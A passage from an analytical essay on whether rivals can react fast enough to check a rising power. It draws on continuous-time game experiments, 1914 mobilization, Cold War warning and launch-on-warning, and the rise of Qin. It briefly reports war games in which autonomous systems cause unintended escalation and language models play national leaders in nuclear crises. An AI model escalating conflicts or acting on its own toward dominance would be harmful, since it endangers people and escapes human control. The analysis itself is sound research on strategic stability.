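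Shortening the game from 280 seconds to 10 made everything happen 28 times faster, while the players' reflexes stayed the same. In a bid for dominance, this corresponds to a shorter lock-in time with an unchanged reaction time. Both players rushed and did badly. Neither came to dominate, since both had the same chance to go first. Powell's model of first-strike advantages has a similar result, in which both sides would prefer peace but find it too risky to wait.

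Stopping the clock restored full restraint without making any player quicker, because a rule gave the slower player time to answer before anything else could happen. The software enforced that rule, so no player could have broken it.

### Contests of uncertain length

In both experiments, players' restraint depended on how long a response took compared with the length of the game. Players also knew in advance how long the game would last, and rivals for power usually don't have that information.

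*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) compared games that had fixed endings with games that had random ones. Its 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, played a prisoner's dilemma on touch screens and could switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second. Each player gained 1 point a second when both cooperated and nothing when both defected. When only one defected, that player gained 2 points a second and the other lost 2. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds. In others, the computer decided at random every 0.16 seconds whether to stop, with the odds set so that games lasted 20 or 60 seconds on average.

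In the longer games, the median cooperation rate was nearly the same with a fixed ending (84 percent) as with a random one (85 percent). In the shorter games, it was 79 percent with a fixed ending but only 47 percent with a random one. Experiments with separate rounds had found more cooperation in short games when the ending was random, as one would expect if a known last round encourages people to defect.

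In games with a fixed ending, players also learned to cooperate for longer. In the 60-second games, pairs who stopped cooperating for good did so an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in their first six games and 7.1 seconds before the end in their last five. In games with separate rounds, by contrast, people usually learn to defect sooner as they gain experience.

Bigoni and colleagues attribute the low cooperation in short random games to slow learning. Some of these games ended too soon for cooperation to be worthwhile. A player who always defected could exploit a willing cooperator for about a second and a half before the cooperator gave up, which was most of a very short game. Averaged over the possible lengths, such a defector earned 0.48 points a second in the short random games, compared with 0.14 in the short fixed ones. Cooperation still earned more, but this was harder for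 players to learn. In an additional treatment, the experimenters used the same mixture of lengths but announced each one beforehand. The comparison showed that the unpredictability of the lengths slowed the growth of cooperation more than their variation did.

So a fast response restrains people only when they expect the contest to last long enough for the response to hurt. In Bologna a random draw ended the game, and neither player could influence when that happened. An actor that could end the contest by winning would have a stronger reason to gamble on winning before the response hurt.

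### Groups that have to respond together

Checks on a powerful actor often need several rivals to act at once. Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014), in *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, tested whether fast reactions still sustain cooperation in a group of four. Each player had 25 tokens to keep or put into a common pool. A kept token gave its owner 1 point, while a token in the pool gave every member of the group 0.3 points. If all four contributed everything, each would get 30 points, compared with 25 if they all kept their tokens. But a player could do better still by contributing nothing while the others contributed.

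The game lasted ten minutes. In one treatment players could change their contributions at any moment (continuous play), and in another only once a minute. In some groups, players could also type messages to each other. Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2012) reported in a working paper that continuous play raised the median contribution from 10.75 tokens to the full 25 in groups with messages, but only from 0.7 to 3.9 in groups without them.

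Speed did so little by itself because cooperation is harder to signal and sustain in a group of four than in a pair. In the two-player game, a brief switch to cooperation is an obvious offer, and a defection punishes the only other player. In a group of four, a player who suddenly contributes more may be inviting the others to follow or taking a turn, and they can't tell which. Players also can't punish a single free rider, because withholding tokens hurts all the others equally. Once one member refuses to contribute, the other three lose points if they keep contributing, since each token then returns only 0.9 points to the three together.

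Players who could chat solved this by making agreements. In continuous play, agreements that included all four members almost always held, and the group quickly pressured anyone who deviated. Agreements among three usually collapsed. When players could move only once a minute, three groups reached a four-person agreement before the late stages, and members broke two of those agreements. A menu of ready-made messages such as "go left" made no significant difference, so the freedom to explain and promise seems to have mattered.

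These results come from only five or six groups per treatment. The small gain from continuous play without messages could easily be chance, but the larger gain with messages is better established. The experiment also differs from the prisoner's dilemma in its payoffs and range of choices, so the number of players may not explain the whole difference. However, Oprea and colleagues cite another experiment in which groups of twelve played a different game, and continuous play didn't encourage cooperation there either.

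Hamilton's state legislatures had to write to each other before they could combine their forces, which added to their reaction time. The experiment suggests that rivals can't just skip this communication to react faster. Four rivals who each react in half a second may still fail to restrain anyone if they have no way to agree on what to do.

### Equal reflexes and small stakes

These four experiments test whether a shorter lag for everybody produces more restraint, and with two players it clearly does. None of them gave one player faster reactions than another, so they don't show what happens when one side can act much faster than its rival.

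The model that Friedman and Oprea used assumes that both players have the same lag, but it can be extended to players with different lags. Suppose again that defecting alone pays 18 points and mutual defection 4, and that each player expects the other to cooperate to the end unless provoked. One player needs an eighth of the game to react and the other needs a hundredth. The fast player gains by defecting at any time in the last 29 percent of the game, because the slow player takes so long to respond. The slow player gains only by defecting in the last 2 percent. Each player's temptation to defect depends on the opponent's reaction time, so a player who becomes faster reduces the rival's temptation but not their own.

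Something like this happened by accident in Santa Cruz. About 13 seconds into one game, a player switched to defection and back before the other could react, earning a fraction of a cent, and then did it many times in a row. The victim couldn't answer any single switch in time but noticed the pattern and defected, and the switching stopped. Slower rivals may therefore be able to restrain a faster one when each gain is small and the game goes on, but they would have no chance to respond if a single quick switch settled the game.

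The experiments couldn't include a move like that. Losing players lost cents or at most a few dollars, and the next game started from scratch, usually with someone else. Students' willingness to risk a fraction of a cent on a partner's good faith may not tell us much about how governments would act when their survival is at risk.

### War games with machines in command

Players in the laboratory also saw exactly what their partners did, whereas rivals in a crisis often misread each other. According to the theory of repeated games, faster responses can make things worse when players misread each other's actions.

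Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, explored this danger in a war game for their 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. They found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. They also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals humans send in a confrontation, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate.

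If RAND's researchers are right about those signals, the result fits the laboratory evidence better than it first appears. The students kept cooperating partly because they could retaliate quickly and partly because they could make peace quickly. When a player in the continuous treatment defected before the last ten seconds, that player switched back unprompted in 82 percent of cases, and in another 16 percent the partner made the first conciliatory move. Friedman and Oprea found that pairs resumed cooperating 85 percent of the time. A machine that retaliated in milliseconds but didn't recognize a peace offer could escalate a conflict but couldn't respond to the other side's attempts to end it.

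However, a war game is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Analysts usually play a scenario once or a few times and don't repeat it with slower machines, so a game can show how speed could cause trouble but not how often it would. The expectation about signals also dates from 2020, and today's language models are far better at interpreting what people write and say. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related worry about "flash wars", which is still based mostly on reasoning about how fast automated weapons could respond to each other's moves.

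Newer simulations put language models in the role of national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne puts leading models through seven nuclear crises and concludes that they reason about them in sophisticated ways. The models choose from a ladder of 30 options, including proposing a ceasefire, limited nuclear use and nuclear attacks on cities. Some scenarios have no time limit, while others have a limit of between 12 and 20 turns.

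This design can show how models behave as a deadline approaches, but it doesn't test reaction lag. A limit of 12 turns restricts how long the crisis can last, much like the fixed endings in Bologna, without making one side slower to notice or answer the other's moves. The scenarios also differ in what each side has at stake and in whether striking first gives an advantage, so if models escalate more in a scenario with a deadline, the deadline isn't necessarily the cause.

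Faster machines would matter most to a government that had to respond before an attack destroyed its means of responding. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists several dangers, including the speed of AI-enabled warfare, accidents and machine miscalculation, but concludes that stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on forces that can retaliate after a first strike. A government that is confident it has such forces can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, even when its opponent moves much faster.

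## Mobilization timetables and warning time, 1914 to the Cold War

### Calling up an army in 1914

The great powers of 1914 reacted at different speeds, unlike the players in the laboratory games. Their general staffs had spent years estimating how quickly each rival could get an army to the frontier.

European armies kept only some of their soldiers in uniform in peacetime. The rest were reservists, men who had finished their military service and gone home. To mobilize, a government summoned them by telegram and poster. They reported to depots, collected uniforms and rifles, joined their regiments and boarded trains, which ran on schedules that staff officers had prepared long before. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Stephen Van Evera, 1984) notes that an army could multiply its strength in two weeks this way. For more than two weeks in August 1914, a German troop train crossed the Rhine at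 Cologne about every ten minutes.

Germany and France both ordered general mobilization on August 1. The French attacked in Lorraine on August 14, and the main German advance through Belgium began four days later. Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilization on July 31 and opened its main offensive against Russia about three weeks later. Britain, which had only a small professional army to ship across the Channel, entered the war on August 4 and fought its first battle on August 23. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30 and could field a first wave in a little over two weeks, but its reservists had to travel much farther on a thinner railway network, and the most distant units needed a month or more.

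German planners built their strategy on that gap. Under the plan associated with Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the general staff, most of the German army would march through Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks, while a small force guarded the Russian border. Trains would then carry the troops east to fight the Russians. The British ambassador in Berlin said that Germany "has the speed and Russia has the numbers". The attack on France therefore had a lock-in time of about 42 days, and the plan could succeed only if Russia took about that long to deploy its full strength.

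Russia was reducing the time it needed to mobilize. French loans were paying for new railways toward the German border, and a program of 1913–14 was due to enlarge the peacetime army by 40 percent. According to the historian Norman Stone, Russia planned to have almost a hundred divisions ready within 18 days by 1917, only three days later than Germany. To defeat France within those 18 days, the German army would have had to win in less than half the shortest time its planners thought possible.

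Van Evera collects the reactions of German leaders. In May 1914 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and proposed provoking a war before then. In July Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg warned that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had completed its railways in Poland. He later admitted that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". This is the commitment problem that Powell models, and in this case German leaders had estimated when the shift in power would come. Russia's slow mobilization gave its neighbors warning, but it also gave Germany a chance to strike first, and that chance looked most valuable when Germany was about to lose it.

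Russia attacked before it was ready. Its troops crossed into East Prussia on August 17, and by the end of the month Russia had suffered a disastrous defeat at Tannenberg. But the invasion alarmed Moltke enough that he sent two army corps east from the campaign in France. They arrived too late for Tannenberg and missed the Battle of the Marne, where the French and British stopped the German advance in September. Historians disagree about how much those two corps would have mattered there. Still, Russia's weak but early attack may have helped France more than a strong one a month later would have.

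Austria-Hungary took a similar risk and failed more completely. According to the sociologist Richard Hamilton in *War Planning*, its generals meant to crush Serbia quickly and then move their forces northeast to Galicia before the Russians arrived. The Russians came sooner than expected, so the Austrians left Serbia undefeated, rushed to Galicia and lost a third of their army in a mismanaged offensive.

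### The value of a day

Leaders in July 1914 counted time in days and sometimes hours. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned the cabinet that once Germany had begun preparing, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every day it delayed calling up reservists. Moltke told the Austrians that every hour made the situation worse.

Van Evera argues that the incentive to move first depends on how long a side can keep its preparations secret, how much a secret start increases its share of the forces, and how much territory that increase would let it take or hold. He estimates the first from the record of the 1914 crisis, in which governments noticed signs of most major secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within one or two days. Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on July 30. Germany had reliable confirmation before noon the next day and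 ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m., 19 hours after the Russian order. Less conspicuous measures took longer to detect. German intelligence needed about two days to conclude that Russia's preliminary preparations had begun, and about as long to discover the French ones. If a rival would otherwise have mobilized first, a state could therefore gain at most two to four days by mobilizing before it.

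The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently believed that his country could mobilize without Germany finding out at once. He was astonished when the German ambassador came to the ministry with one of the red posters calling up reservists. Russians also had reason to fear that other countries could mobilize undetected, because Russian intelligence had missed Austria's secret mobilization in Galicia in 1912.

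Two to four days is a small lead, and Van Evera thinks it frightened people because they badly overestimated the power of attack. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all strengthened the defender. Ferdinand Foch, a leading French military theorist, argued instead that faster fire favored the attacker. He reasoned that if two thousand men attack a thousand and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers have an advantage of a thousand bullets a minute, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, the advantage grows to ten thousand. He did not account for the trenches that protected defenders while attackers advanced on foot.

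If generals had understood that no army could turn a small head start into a decisive victory, a few days' delay would have mattered much less. The ground Joffre feared losing would have been a setback but not a catastrophe. In other contests for power too, the easier it is to recover from a rival's first gains, the longer those gains take to lock in, and the less anyone needs to hurry.

Jack Snyder, writing in the same year as Van Evera, argued that soldiers believed in attack because an offensive plan let a general staff decide where and how the war would begin, justified larger forces and gave officers more independence from civilians. On this account, Germany's dependence on speed was partly a choice. Moltke's uncle, an earlier chief of the general staff, had planned to defend in the west and make only a limited attack on Russia, which would not have required beating France in six weeks.

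Van Evera himself calls the war preemptive only "in some modest measure", because the evidence about motives is patchy. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, seems to have felt little of the pressure that Joffre and Moltke described. He thought Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first. A side that mobilizes faster should be able to wait longer before responding. Falkenhayn drew that conclusion, but Moltke did not because his plan already used Germany's advantage in speed for the attack on France.

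### Timetables and statesmen

The English historian A. J. P. Taylor went furthest in blaming railway timetables for the war. In *War by Timetable* (1969), he argued that no government had wanted a general war, but that mobilization plans could not be stopped or changed once begun, and this forced statesmen into one.

Some of the events of 1914 support Taylor. On August 1, the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the whole army east and leave France alone. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, and the general staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern war the year before. Germany also could not mobilize and keep its troops waiting behind the border, as Russia or France could. Its units had to attack almost at once, because the march through Belgium required them to capture the railway junction at Liège before the Belgians could prepare its defenses or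 blow up its tunnels. The generals kept this so secret that, according to Van Evera, Bethmann did not know about it.

Other evidence suggests that the plans were less rigid than the officers claimed. Van Evera notes that soldiers in Germany and Russia exaggerated how hard it was to change the plans because they disliked the alternatives. Hamilton describes prewar planning as disorderly, with conflicting views of the threat and major last-minute changes. At one point, two groups of leaders in Italy were carrying out different war plans.

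In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that statesmen understood what mobilization meant and did not lose control of it. On July 24 and 25, the Russian government decided on preparatory measures that would let it mobilize faster later, and it tried to hide them, which it would have had no reason to do if it had thought them harmless. A Russian document from 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy during such preparations. Russia could not make its trains run faster in a week, but it could start early in secret. The purpose was to get so far ahead that Germany could no longer carry out its plan against France.

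Trachtenberg thinks that much of the German generals' impatience in 1914, which some historians treat as plain aggression, was a response to intelligence reports about Russia. He is also struck by how little thought any government gave to the terms of a possible settlement. It was the danger of war that might have made them compromise, so diplomacy could not have run its course before military preparations began.

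Dale Copeland, replying in the same forum, considers the order of the mobilizations a distraction. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it might never again have such a good opportunity, and that France and Russia mobilized because they saw that war was coming within days.

Whether more time could have helped preserve peace in July 1914 depends largely on whether Bethmann, the German chancellor, sincerely wanted a settlement. At three in the morning on July 30, having just learned that Russia was mobilizing against Austria, he demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated solution. Russia ordered general mobilization fifteen hours later. If Bethmann meant it, fifteen hours was far too short for Vienna to answer and for St. Petersburg to hear about it, and the proposal might have had a chance if armies had taken months to assemble.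 If Copeland is right that German leaders wanted war, they would have used those months to find a better pretext.

### NATO and the Warsaw Pact

During the Cold War, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and American-led NATO faced each other across divided Germany. NATO planners assumed the Pact would attack and begin mobilizing first. Many of NATO's reinforcements would have to cross the Atlantic, so analysts tried to estimate how much a few days' delay would weaken its defense.

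Frances Lussier made one such estimate for the US Congressional Budget Office in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (1988). Her method scores each combat unit by the number, quality and importance of its weapons, relative to an American armored division, and adds up the scores on each side. It ignores aircraft, training, morale and leadership. She considered three cases, each covering the 90 days after the Warsaw Pact began to mobilize.

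| NATO's delay | Who takes part | Time to ready the least prepared Soviet divisions | Pact strength divided by NATO strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | France fights; Poland and Czechoslovakia do not | Up to 90 days | Never above 1.3 |
| 4 days | All allies on both sides | Up to 60 days | 1.5 to 1.7 after the first 15 days |
| 7 days | France stays out; Poland and Czechoslovakia fight | 25 days | Above 3.7 on day 2, and always above 1.7 |

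Most experts whom Lussier consulted or cites put the highest ratio NATO could withstand across the whole front between 1.2 and 2.0. By that standard, NATO looks strong in the first case, roughly able to hold in the second and in serious trouble in the third. Even with a four-day delay, the Pact could have concentrated its forces to reach a ratio above 3 in parts of the north.

The cases in the table differ in more than the length of the delay, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of each day. The peak of 3.7 comes on day 2, when NATO would not have started mobilizing under a four-day delay either, so the three additional days cannot have caused it. Whether France fought and how quickly Soviet reserve divisions became usable may have mattered as much as the date of NATO's decision.

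Lussier's comparison of possible remedies further illustrates the value of time. Barriers along the border between the two German states, such as wooded slopes and ditches that defenders would blast open in wartime, would have slowed an invasion, though not stopped it, while NATO moved its troops into place. She estimated that they might cut the Pact's advantage by 20 percent on the tenth day, for between $700 million and $5 billion. Modernizing American weapons would have cost about $48 billion and adding an American division about $41 billion, and each would have reduced the ratio by about 2 percent. The comparison is inexact because she measured the effect of the added division on day 60 and considered the barriers' effect hard to quantify, but the barriers would have been far cheaper. They would also have had a drawback for West Germans, because a fortified border would have emphasized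 the division of their country.

The Pact also had to choose between attacking quickly with the troops it already had in place and bringing up more from the Soviet Union, which would give NATO days or weeks of warning. American analysts disagreed about which it would choose. CIA analysts judged in *Soviet Concepts for Initial Military Operations Against NATO in Central Europe* (1977) that Soviet planners no longer considered a build-up from the Soviet Union essential, because the 58 divisions already in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia could start a general offensive. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviets would need about two weeks to prepare even for a rapid attack, and that their doctrine called for reinforcements first. Many experts interviewed for the GAO's *NATO-Warsaw Pact* (1988) doubted that the Pact had enough troops near the front for a large manpower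 advantage in a short-notice attack. Posen judged in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?* (1988) that the two sides' ground forces were roughly equal, provided that NATO mobilized reasonably promptly and received credit for its greater spending on command and logistics.

NATO's delay is an assumption in these estimates. In a real crisis, the delay would have depended on when a dozen or more governments agreed that the danger was serious enough to call up their reserves.

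### Warnings that came in time and decisions that did not

In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the American political scientist Richard Betts examined cases that included the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. The victims had usually received plenty of warning, but they were caught unprepared because their leaders doubted the warnings, hoped diplomacy would still work, feared provoking the other side or did not want to pay for another false alarm.

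Israel in 1973 is the clearest example. Its small standing army was supposed to hold the borders until reservists arrived, and Israel planned on at least 48 hours' notice. That spring, Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, so Israel took costly precautions, but no attack came. In early October, Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian and Syrian forces mass at the borders and judged that war was unlikely. Early on October 6, a well-placed source warned that the attack would come that day. The chief of staff asked for full mobilization, and cabinet leaders spent part of the morning arguing over how many reservists to call up. They also decided against striking first, partly to keep American support. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon.

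Detection had taken days and the final decision took hours, but officials lost most of the time in between, explaining away what they were seeing. The governments of 1914 moved much faster. Their plans needed only a signature, and their advisers told them that a day's delay could be fatal. Leaders who treat every warning as urgent may rush into a preventable war, but waiting for certainty may use up the time that the warning gave them.

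Betts did not expect better intelligence to solve this. More reports bring more false alarms as well as more true ones, and the calculation about noisy alarms in repeated games suggests why leaders then wait for further evidence. Betts advised military planners to assume that their governments would decide late and to design forces that could cope with the delay.

### Retaliation after the blow

Nuclear weapons made that advice much more urgent. A bomber took many hours to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. If officers need five minutes to confirm an attack and crews need ten to receive their orders and launch, a president has at most 15 minutes to decide how to respond to intercontinental missiles, and possibly no time to decide how to respond to submarine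 missiles.

In 1958, before the United States or the Soviet Union had many missiles, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which attacked the common belief that two nuclear-armed states would automatically deter each other. He argued that deterrence depended on how many weapons a country would still have after the other side had struck first, and whether it could use them. The surviving forces would need orders from commanders who were also under attack, enough fuel to reach the enemy and some way through its defenses. Hundreds of bombers parked at a few known bases might not deter an attack, however destructive they were on paper. They might even invite one, since an enemy could destroy most of them at once.

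A vulnerable force is useful only if the order to use it arrives before the enemy's warheads do. A force that can survive an attack, such as submarines hidden at sea, can retaliate an hour or a week later, so its government does not have to order a launch within 30 minutes. The United States, the Soviet Union and later Britain and France all put missiles on submarines. They also hardened missile silos and dispersed bombers, and they built protected command posts because submarines would be of little use without orders.

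The Cold War is probably the strongest case of a check on power surviving a sharp drop in reaction time. The time available to respond to an attack fell from weeks to minutes, yet neither superpower gained the ability to impose its will on the other. They preserved the balance by making quick reaction less necessary, which was possible because even a small surviving fraction of a nuclear arsenal can inflict unbearable damage. Few other kinds of power have that property. For example, a company that has lost nine-tenths of its customers to a faster rival cannot use the remaining tenth to ruin that rival.

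Survivable nuclear forces also deter only attacks that a government would plausibly answer with nuclear weapons. If Soviet troops had seized one West German city overnight and stopped, an American president would have had to accept the loss, fight with whatever conventional forces were ready, or use nuclear weapons and risk the destruction of American cities. So NATO kept worrying about mobilization times long after both sides had missile submarines at sea.

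### Launching on warning

Both superpowers had weapons they could hold back during an attack, but they also prepared to launch land-based missiles on warning, after sensors had detected an attack but before the warheads landed. Launching on warning keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, and it may discourage an enemy from targeting them. But it forces leaders to decide in a hurry, as in 1914, and the danger is much greater because nobody can recall a missile after launch. Bomber crews can take off on an uncertain alarm and turn back if it proves false.

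Several Cold War warnings of nuclear attack were false. In November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live American warning system and produced signs of a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip generated false reports of incoming missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because ground radar had not confirmed the launches and he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

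A simple calculation shows why such alarms deserve suspicion. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack is one in a thousand in any year, the sensors would certainly detect it, and they also produce one convincing false alarm every ten years. A convincing alarm is then about a hundred times more likely to be false than real. A more accurate sensor or a second, independent one improves those odds, while less time for checking worsens them. Such a second sensor prevented a mistaken response in 1983.

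The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, which became operational in the 1980s. Leaders could activate it in a crisis to give officers in a protected bunker the authority to retaliate if a nuclear attack cut off communications with the high command. Western writers have often called it a doomsday machine. Valery Yarynich, who worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, defended it as a reason for leaders not to panic, since they could wait out an uncertain warning knowing that a response would follow even if they died. The argument about restraint is sound, but Soviet leaders kept the system secret, so it could do little to deter the Americans.

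The United States and Russia still keep land-based missiles that they can launch within minutes. The case for keeping them ready to launch so quickly weakens as their missile submarines become more secure, and would strengthen if new sensors made the submarines easier to find.

### Forty-two days' notice

Governments can also agree to give each other time to react. In Europe, their first such agreements covered military exercises, because a large exercise is hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. Both involve calling up men, moving tanks by rail and filling depots near the border.

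The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called for states to announce maneuvers by more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The Stockholm Document of 1986 doubled the notice to 42 days, about as long as German planners in 1914 had expected to need to defeat France, and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It also required states to invite foreign observers to the larger exercises and accept a limited number of mandatory inspections. Its successor, the Vienna Document of 1990, keeps the 42 days and, after several revisions, applies to exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, among other thresholds.

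These rules make an unannounced concentration of troops suspicious in itself, which helps a government's neighbors, though they don't slow down a government that has decided to attack, since it can break them. Officials have a better reason to act when they might otherwise spend weeks wondering whether they are watching an exercise, and this shortens the part of reaction time that Betts found most troublesome. An honest government also benefits, because its rivals are less likely to mistake its exercises for an attack.

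A large loophole in the agreements lets a government skip the 42 days' notice if it orders an exercise without telling its own troops beforehand. Russia announced a snap exercise of 150,000 troops on February 26, 2014, and its soldiers seized the Crimean parliament the next day.

The Vienna Document, a political commitment rather than a treaty, remains in force, but states last updated it in 2011, and Russia has stopped taking part in the yearly exchange of data about military forces. Members can demand that another member explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Ukraine did this on February 11, 2022, when Russian troops were massed along its borders, and said Russia failed to answer. By then, American officials had been warning of an invasion for about three months. Ukraine ordered general mobilization on February 24, after the invasion had begun. President Volodymyr Zelensky later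 said that preparing the public earlier would have cost the economy $7 billion a month and driven people out of the country. The delay made the first days more dangerous, but regular troops and local volunteers held Kyiv until the reservists arrived.

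## Historical datasets on whether states balance when they have time

Ukraine had about three months of public warning before Russia invaded in 2022. Most shifts in power take far longer, so if time to react preserves a balance, states should usually be able to stop a rival that rises over decades. Balance-of-power theory predicts that they will. In the version the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz published in 1979, states want to survive and have no government above them, so they balance against any state that threatens to dominate the rest.

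### Balancing outside modern Europe

Waltz thought balance-of-power theory held for any system of independent states, but most of the evidence came from Europe, where coalitions eventually defeated both Napoleon and Hitler. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) object in *The Balance of Power in World History* that European history cannot show whether a theory developed to explain Europe works anywhere else. With six colleagues, they studied Assyria and its neighbors from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, northern India from about 600 to 232 BCE, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

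In the study, a system counted as balanced if at least two great powers shared the lead, and as dominated if one state had political and military control over most of it. In case after case, one state came to dominate, though not always quickly. Assyria's empire grew for more than two centuries before it reached its greatest extent, so its neighbors had several generations to see the threat.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing tends to be "slow and inefficient". States far from the danger leave balancing to those nearby, who may decide that submitting is safer than fighting. Others join the rising power for a share of the gains. Often several states look dangerous at once, and an alliance that brings down one of them clears the way for another. As a result, one state may become dominant before its rivals unite. On this account, reaction time still matters, but a large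 group of quarreling states may need more than a century to unite.

Rulers can also control more territory when they can move people and messages faster, and a new method of administration can let one empire expand rapidly. Rivals could copy the method, but reforms that strengthen a state usually take something away from powerful people at home, who therefore resist them.

These cases are not a random sample. Historians may know most about ancient systems that ended in empire, because empires kept records, and that would make domination look more common than it was. Balances also sometimes returned with little help from the original rivals, because an expanding empire ran into new opponents at its edges, much as Russia and the United States later entered European wars from outside.

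The political scientist Daniel Nexon was similarly skeptical of the theory after reviewing four books on it. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he concluded that the evidence contradicts its stronger versions but may be consistent with a weaker one, in which states try to balance but a balance does not necessarily result.

### The rise of Qin

Few states have had as long to respond to a rival as the neighbors of Qin, which unified China in 221 BCE. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) shows that Chinese states behaved much as Waltz would expect for more than three centuries before Qin's rise. Several tried to dominate the others, and each fell to an alliance, a neighbor or its own overexpansion.

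Qin was one of the weaker powers when it began reforms in 356 BCE. It introduced universal conscription, gave land to every registered man and taxed almost everything households produced above subsistence. It also replaced nobles with officials chosen for ability and extended government control down to individual families. Over the previous three centuries, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Between 356 and 221 BCE, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51. Its rivals responded with only eight alliances. By Hui's count, Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three beat Qin without stopping its rise.

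For the first 72 of the 135 years, Qin did not look like the main danger. Another state, Qi, was stronger for much of that time, and in 284 BCE Qin helped a coalition crush it. Hui thinks the threat from Qin was unmistakable after that. By 257 BCE, Qin held about half the territory in the system. Even so, an alliance under a single commander drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River in 247 BCE, and Hui considers unification more or less inevitable only after that alliance dissolved. By Hui's dates, Qin's rivals therefore had about 37 years to stop Qin once the threat was unmistakable.

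The six states that Qin eventually conquered spent much of the period fighting each other. Of the 95 wars since 356 BCE, 27 involved attacks among them. When Qin prepared to invade Chu in 279 BCE, it asked Zhao, which still had a strong army, for a peace agreement so that nobody would attack it from behind. Zhao agreed. Chu lost the western half of its territory, and 17 years later Qin attacked Zhao.

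Qin also worked to keep its opponents divided. In 312 BCE, it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land to abandon an alliance with Qi, but handed over only six. After its defeat in 247 BCE, it bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumor that the allied commander, a Wei general, wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart. Bribes like these delayed the rivals' response and cost less than reforms to speed up Qin's campaigns would have.

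Qin expanded piece by piece for more than a century, then deliberately sped up near the end. Its strategist Li Si warned the king, "If Qin still proceeds slowly, then the states may recover" and ally again. He thought the other states could still save themselves if they had more time, even after wasting so much of it. Qin began its final campaigns in 236 BCE and conquered all six states between 230 and 221 BCE.

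Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, puts more weight on how Qin's moves looked to others. All three coalitions against Wei and the state of Qi succeeded, but only four of the eight against Qin did. (Hui counts three successes against Qin, since which coalitions succeeded is a matter of judgment.) Qi Haixia argues that Wei and Qi provoked fierce resistance by trying to annex large states whole, which violated the norms of the time, whereas Qin mostly took cities and pieces of land until nobody could stop it. The list of coalitions supports this explanation only weakly. Coalitions succeeded in four of the five cases where their target had violently annexed a large state, and in three of the six where it had not.

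A slow rise can hide a threat. Qin's neighbors apparently didn't see the shift in power against them until late. By contrast, the declining side in Krainin's model foresees the whole shift, and German leaders in 1914 thought they foresaw the one they faced.

Hui contrasts Qin with revolutionary and Napoleonic France, whose innovations alarmed the rest of Europe almost immediately. France dominated much of the continent about two decades after its revolution but lost that position within a few more years, while Qin's slower bid succeeded. But France was also handicapped by its reliance on allies, who supplied half of the 600,000 troops that Napoleon sent into Russia in 1812. These allies could change sides, and Britain was rich enough to pay them to do so. Qin had raised an army of the same size from its own population.

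### Land powers and sea powers

Europe remains the best case for the theory, though rivals' vigilance may not fully explain why no state dominated it for long. Hui argues that for most of the period before Napoleon, Europe's strongest rulers were too weak to dominate anyone for long. They hired mercenaries, borrowed on ruinous terms and sold public offices, so they could rarely finish off a major enemy or hold what they had conquered. Because would-be conquerors kept running out of money, their rivals had plenty of time to react but may not have needed to do much.

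In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Jack Levy and William Thompson (2007) report that European great powers systematically formed alliances against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker. This suggests that they usually started late, ignoring the early part of a rise, when stopping it would have been easiest, and responding only as lock-in approached. In Europe, they usually still responded soon enough to prevent it.

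Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined coalitions over the last five centuries and found that states often balanced within Europe but did so much less often in the global maritime system. When power in that system was more concentrated, states formed fewer and smaller coalitions against the leading sea power, and they allied with it more often and in larger numbers.

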